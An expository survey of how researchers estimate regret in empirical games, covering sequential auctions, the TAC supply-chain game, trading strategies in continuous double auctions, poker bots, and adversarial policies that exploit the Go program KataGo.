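Neither method is practical for general auctions of many bundles. For a first-price auction with six bidders and eight goods, Balcan and colleagues' error bound contains the term 7¹⁶√8/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. Getting that term below 1 would take N to about 10²⁸ samples. Pieroth and Sandholm suggest that auctions with more structure, such as those with substitute goods, may allow much smaller bounds. They leave applying their method to computed equilibria to future work.

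### Auctions with several rounds

In a sequential auction, a bidder's second bid can depend on the first round's result, and a different first bid can change how the others bid later, so the analyst can no longer check one bid at a time.

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, train neural networks to bid and then check the result with a separate program. The program divides each player's observations and actions into a fixed number of levels, simulates many games, and searches for the best strategy that uses only those levels. The check usually used 64 levels and about two million simulations. A two-stage game took about two minutes on one graphics processor, and a similar four-stage game took about five hours.

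In one test, bidders who each wanted only one item competed for identical goods sold one at a time, with one more bidder than goods. The estimated gains are against strategies trained with a common reinforcement learning method and are averaged over ten runs. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

| Goods sold | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
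| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | −0.0016 | 0.0039 |

The gains are small next to the equilibrium payoff, which is 0.25 per bidder when two goods are sold. The negative estimate means the best strategy found with 64 levels did worse than the trained network. True regret is never negative, so these figures aren't upper bounds. Pieroth and colleagues also ran the program on an exact equilibrium, where the true gain is zero. With few simulations it greatly overestimated the gain, and with many simulations the estimate fell below zero because the levels were too coarse.

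As the numbers of levels and simulations grow without limit, the estimate provably becomes at least as high as the gain from any deviation whose actions change gradually with the player's observations. The theorem gives no margin of error for a finite run. It also requires continuous payoffs, which auctions don't have, so the evidence for auctions is experimental.

An example shows why the opponents' strategies must change gradually too. A leader chooses a number, and a follower responds with 1 if the number is exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff equals the response. A grid of fractions never includes √2, so the program reports a best payoff of −1 however fine the grid is, although the leader could earn 1 by choosing √2.

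Pieroth and colleagues also applied the program where no equilibrium formula was available. In two-round second-price auctions, training repeatedly led two bidders to bid more than in the known equilibrium and the third to bid less. The estimated gains from deviating were below 0.001, which is good evidence, but not proof, of an approximate equilibrium.

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) gives a strict upper bound for sequential auctions in which bidders use step strategies. The method bounds the gain available within each round from finitely many tested points, then works back from the last round to bound the total. Runs took 22 core-hours for three bidders and two goods, and 176 for five bidders and four goods. The calculation uses pattern search at the tested points, so the bound can be too low if the search misses a better bid.

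### Which simulators satisfy the assumptions

The analyst can use the smoothness argument when they can derive L from the simulator's equations, which may be possible in a model of price competition where demand changes gradually with price. Simulated payoffs alone can't establish L, because a narrow peak between two tested prices would not show up in the results.

Randomness can make an expected payoff smooth even when the payoff in each run jumps. In the two-bidder auction, opposing bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so raising a bid by 0.01 changes the chance of winning by at most 0.02. The expected payoff therefore changes by at most 3 per unit of the bid, counting both the chance of winning and the higher price. If tested bids are 0.01 apart, every bid between them is within 0.005 of a tested one, so the test understates the best expected payoff by at most 0.015. This calculation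 requires knowing the distribution of the opposing bids.

Simulators of one-round auctions with independent private values meet Bosshard and colleagues' assumptions under any payment rule, as long as each bidder wants only a few bundles. Risk-averse bidders violate these assumptions because their payoffs aren't linear in their values. These upper bounds all apply to pure strategies, but the equilibrium of an empirical game is often a mixture.

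Most large simulators are further from meeting the assumptions. Wellman and colleagues point out that the simulated strategies usually involve many steps and depend on what players observe. In a stock-market simulator, one extra order can set off a chain of trades, and a trader may react to thousands of earlier prices. An analyst is unlikely to find a useful L for such a simulator and could not test every possible history.

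An analyst may still be able to bound regret over part of the strategy set. In the three-bidder auction from the first section, a shading factor is a number between 0 and 1. If the analyst could prove that a bidder's expected payoff changes by at most 100 per unit of the factor, testing 101 evenly spaced factors would miss a gain of at most 0.5, apart from sampling error. This would show whether a factor below 0.3 offers a large gain, which the original table did not show. The bound would not cover strategies that plan for the later goods.

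## Regret in applied studies and finished game-playing programs

Most applied studies use simulators that are too complicated for the upper bounds in the last section. Researchers solve a game over a few strategies and then have to decide whether its equilibrium is good enough to draw conclusions from. In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues complained that applications either measured the regret of their equilibria in ad hoc ways or did not report it. They cited two studies that Michael Wellman co-wrote, one on preventing manipulation in stock markets and the other on a computer-security tactic in which the defender keeps changing the system under attack.

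Wiedenbeck and colleagues had published bootstrap confidence bounds on regret six years earlier, so a lack of methods doesn't explain this. Computing time doesn't explain it for the stock-market study either, because the two equilibria in Jecmen and colleagues' six-hour runs came from that study.

Some recent methods papers, such as Nguyen and Wellman (2026), measure regret more thoroughly. But that paper compares algorithms on a bargaining game, so it gives little evidence about whether studies of markets and security now measure regret as thoroughly.

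### The cost of a sample in the supply-chain game

In some simulators, even a rough estimate of regret takes a lot of computation. In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, six programs act as computer manufacturers that buy components and sell PCs over 220 simulated days. Each game takes an hour on seven processors, one for each program and one for the server.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) studies six programs from the 2005 tournament. Six programs can fill the six seats in 462 distinct combinations, or profiles. Simulating each one 28 times would take about 90,000 processor-hours, or ten years on one processor. Jordan and colleagues instead assigned programs to pairs of seats, which leaves 56 profiles. They collected 2,110 valid games, at least 28 for each profile, which took about 15,000 processor-hours.

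In the paired game, a deviation means that two manufacturers switch programs at once, whereas true-game regret measures what one manufacturer could gain by switching alone. The difference could matter a lot here, because the programs did badly when they faced many copies of themselves. A manufacturer that switched to a new program alone would face no other copy of it, so the paired game may understate the gain. Jordan and colleagues expected the approximation to work well, as it had in other games, but had not checked it in this one.

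They found a mixed equilibrium of the paired game, then removed one program at a time and looked for a stable mixture of the other five. The regrets below are for those mixtures when all six programs are allowed again.

| Program left out | Regret with all six allowed |
|---|---|
| GoBlueOval | 0 |
| MinneTAC | $0.42 million |
| Deep Maize | $0.49 million |
| PhantAgent | $1.28 million |
| TacTex | $1.46 million |
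| Mertacor | $3.50 million |

An analyst who had never seen Mertacor would have had no evidence of that $3.5 million. For comparison, the winner of the 2005 final averaged $4.74 million per game.

Jordan and colleagues took an equilibrium of four of the 2005 programs and tested three of the best 2006 programs against it. Switching to the new programs gained $4.2 million to $5.3 million under the 2005 rules, and $4.6 million to $6.6 million under the slightly different 2006 rules. The equilibrium had zero regret against the programs used to find it, but a year of further development produced deviations worth more than the previous winner's average profit.

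None of the 2005 programs gained against an equilibrium of the 2006 programs. Mertacor came closest, losing $0.57 million. These results are weaker evidence of stability, because nobody had designed the older programs to play against these opponents.

### Learned traders in continuous double auctions

In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can submit orders at any time, and a trade happens when a new order meets the best existing offer on the other side. Most modern securities markets work this way. Since the early 1990s, researchers have designed many trading strategies for these auctions, usually with evidence that each new one beat some earlier ones. The simplest is Zero Intelligence (ZI), which sets a random profit margin on each order. Later strategies, such as ZIP, GD and GDX, adjust the margin as trading goes on.

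In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman alternated between solving an empirical game of hand-designed trading strategies and training a new trader against its equilibrium. They trained the traders with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action will earn in each situation. *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wright and Wellman, 2018) recounts that the learned traders gained by deviating from a mixed strategy of GDX traders, and also did better than ZIP and a fixed version of ZI. The last equilibrium they reached contained only learned strategies. The earlier equilibria of hand-designed strategies had therefore been stable only because nobody had tried the right deviations. The same approach later improved trading in the competition's travel-agency game, where a second round of training improved on the first.

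These results show that regret was above zero, but a researcher comparing market rules may only need it to be small. Wright and Wellman therefore measured how much a learned trader could gain over well-chosen ZI traders. Earlier comparisons had often used a single arbitrary version of ZI, which is easy to beat. Wright and Wellman simulated a market with 16 traders and a market maker, who always offers to buy and sell. They chose ten ZI settings, formed 101 subsets of one to ten settings, and solved the game for each subset.

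To solve the games, they approximated the 16 traders with four players, much as Jordan and colleagues had paired manufacturers. But they measured regret in the original game, with one trader deviating while the other 15 drew their strategies from the equilibrium. They ran each ZI setting 50,000 times, then gave extra runs to whichever setting still had the best chance of being an improvement. They stopped when even the most optimistic estimate showed no gain, or after 800,000 runs in total. They also trained a Q-learning trader against every equilibrium for a million runs.

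The learned trader gained against every equilibrium, but the gains were smaller against equilibria over larger sets of ZI settings. They averaged 4.4 for sets of eight settings and 4.7 for the full set of ten. The smallest gain was 3.0. Traders in the equilibria of the full set earned about 462, so the learned trader's average gain there was roughly 1%. Wright and Wellman conclude that ZI traders in equilibrium are probably an acceptable model of trading behaviour.

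The 1% is a lower bound, since a trader who could use the full history of orders might gain more. The learner sorted four measurements of the market into three levels each and also knew whether it was buying or selling, so it could distinguish only 162 situations. In a few cases it gained less than the best ZI setting did, which Wright and Wellman attribute to too little training or to instability in the learning.

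| | Supply-chain game, 2005 | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies modelled | 6 tournament programs | Up to 10 settings of ZI |
| Samples | At least 28 games per paired profile | At least 50,000 runs per ZI deviation tested |
| When the analysis stopped | All 56 paired profiles simulated | Empirical regret below a small tolerance, and the other candidates checked |
| Deviations from outside the set | Three programs from 2006 | One Q-learning trader per equilibrium |
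| Gain found | $4.2–5.3 million under the 2005 rules | About 4.7 on a payoff of 462 |

Much of the difference in sampling comes down to cost. Running the supply-chain game 800,000 times would take one processor about 640 years.

### Poker programs

Researchers can also test a finished program without knowing which strategies its designers considered. They build an opponent to beat that program and measure how much the opponent wins. If two copies of a program play each other and take turns in each seat, both break even on average. Whatever the specialised opponent wins is therefore a gain from deviating, and a lower bound on regret.

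Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The designers of these programs had solved a much smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, each program matched the real situation to the nearest one in the small game. The programs were close to equilibrium in their small games, and the top three in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition beat one another by less than 24 milliblinds per hand.

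Lisý and Bowling used local best response as the program's opponent. It estimates the probability of each hand the program could hold and values every action as though nobody would bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it bets 10, the program folds half the time, and local best response has a 30% chance against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5, so local best response bets.

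The table shows how many milliblinds per hand three versions of this opponent won.

| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand. Against the strongest version of local best response in the table, all four programs lost more than four times as much. Act1 lost the least, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

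The middle column shows how much a lower bound depends on the search. An analyst who tried only that version would have found that both Hyperborean programs lost less than a player who always folds. Local best response tends to bet too early, before it has much information about the opponent's hand, and it did far better when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds.

They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had planned only for folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and betting everything. With those options, an exact best response won 90 milliblinds per hand, while local best response lost 536. That loss alone would have revealed nothing about the program's weakness. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The program's regret was therefore 90 in the game its designers had solved and at least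 2,403 in real poker.

### Go programs

Go programs are a more extreme example because they are much stronger than people. KataGo, the leading open-source program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but did not inspect its weights.

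The first opponent that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. They then blocked such passes and trained a new opponent, which led KataGo to form a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The new opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

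Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Two copies of KataGo that alternate colours each average 0. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.94, so KataGo's regret in self-play was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

The opponent that did this loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play. A program could beat 999 opponents out of 1,000 and still have high regret because of the last one. Self-play corrects the mistakes that a similar player would exploit, but a copy of KataGo is unlikely to reach the strange positions in which KataGo fails. In the supply-chain game, too, a program's general strength did not show how well it would do against particular opponents. The 2005 version of TacTex won its tournament, but switching to it from the 2006 equilibrium would have cost a manufacturer almost $6 million, more than switching to any of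 the other ten programs tested.

Later attempts to fix the weakness made it harder to exploit but did not remove it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. The original opponent then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against the improved networks and tried two further defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network.

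| Program | Visits per move | Wins by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. The May 2024 network did worse than that with the same amount of search, even though its training included examples of the two attacks on the December network. This doesn't establish that the May network was weaker, because the two networks faced different opponents and nobody knows how close either opponent came to a best response.

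The nine rounds of attack and defence show most clearly why beating known deviations is not enough. In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and the final version also beat all the earlier ones. Yet the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for the defended program, still won 42% of games. Another new attacker used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence had therefore increased the computing power needed for a successful attack. Most of the new attacks still exploited rings of stones, as KataGo's developer noted about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The variations look much alike to a human player, but the networks did not learn to handle all of them.

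Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because the vision transformer shares the weakness despite its different design. They suggest that PSRO might find such attacks and train a program to resist them, but they did not test this idea.

Reports from 2026 leave open whether current programs are still this easy to exploit. In July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, so the match tested strength under a handicap rather than searching for KataGo's weaknesses. In August, the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves,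 even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His remark fits the earlier experiments, but 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports it without test results or a win rate for any particular version.

### When a restricted strategy set is enough

True-game regret allows a player to switch to any strategy, which is too demanding for some questions. Wellman and colleagues describe the purpose of empirical games as finding out what rational agents would do, under whatever idea of rationality suits the setting, including a limited one. If the traders in a market use only five rules and would never adopt a sixth, a large gain from the sixth would not make a prediction of their behaviour wrong. Restricted-game regret is then the relevant measure, and analysts can estimate it by sampling.

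This argument requires evidence about the actual participants. The modelled rules should account for the orders or bids that participants make, including those in records the analyst did not use to choose the rules. The simulated participants also have to behave like the real ones. In the supply-chain study, the archived programs could not remember earlier games, although TacTex, which won the tournament in 2005 and 2006, adapted from one game to the next in actual play.

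Participants must also respond to differences in payoff within the set, or there is no reason to expect them to reach one of its equilibria. The Deep Maize team had two versions of its program available for the 2006 final and entered the weaker one. In Jordan and colleagues' 2006 equilibrium, switching to the version the team entered would have cost a manufacturer about $0.95 million, while the semi-final version was part of the equilibrium. The team didn't have this analysis at the time, and real firms may know just as little about the strategies they could use.

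It is harder to show that nobody will adopt a new strategy. Cost may be a good reason not to adopt one. If a learned trader raises profits by 1%, a person who makes $100,000 a year from trading would gain $1,000 a year, which would not pay for building the trader. A firm that makes $100 million would gain $1 million. The analyst therefore needs to know the gain per game, how much participants trade, and what a better strategy would cost them.

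The set of strategies in use can also change quickly once someone finds a profitable deviation. In the supply-chain competition, teams rewrote their programs every year. After researchers published the attack on KataGo, people playing online found new variations, which the developer also had to add to the training. Past behaviour is an even weaker guide for studying a new market rule. Traders who had no reason to look for a sixth strategy under the old rule may have a reason under the new one, and the analyst cannot rule that out using records from before the change.
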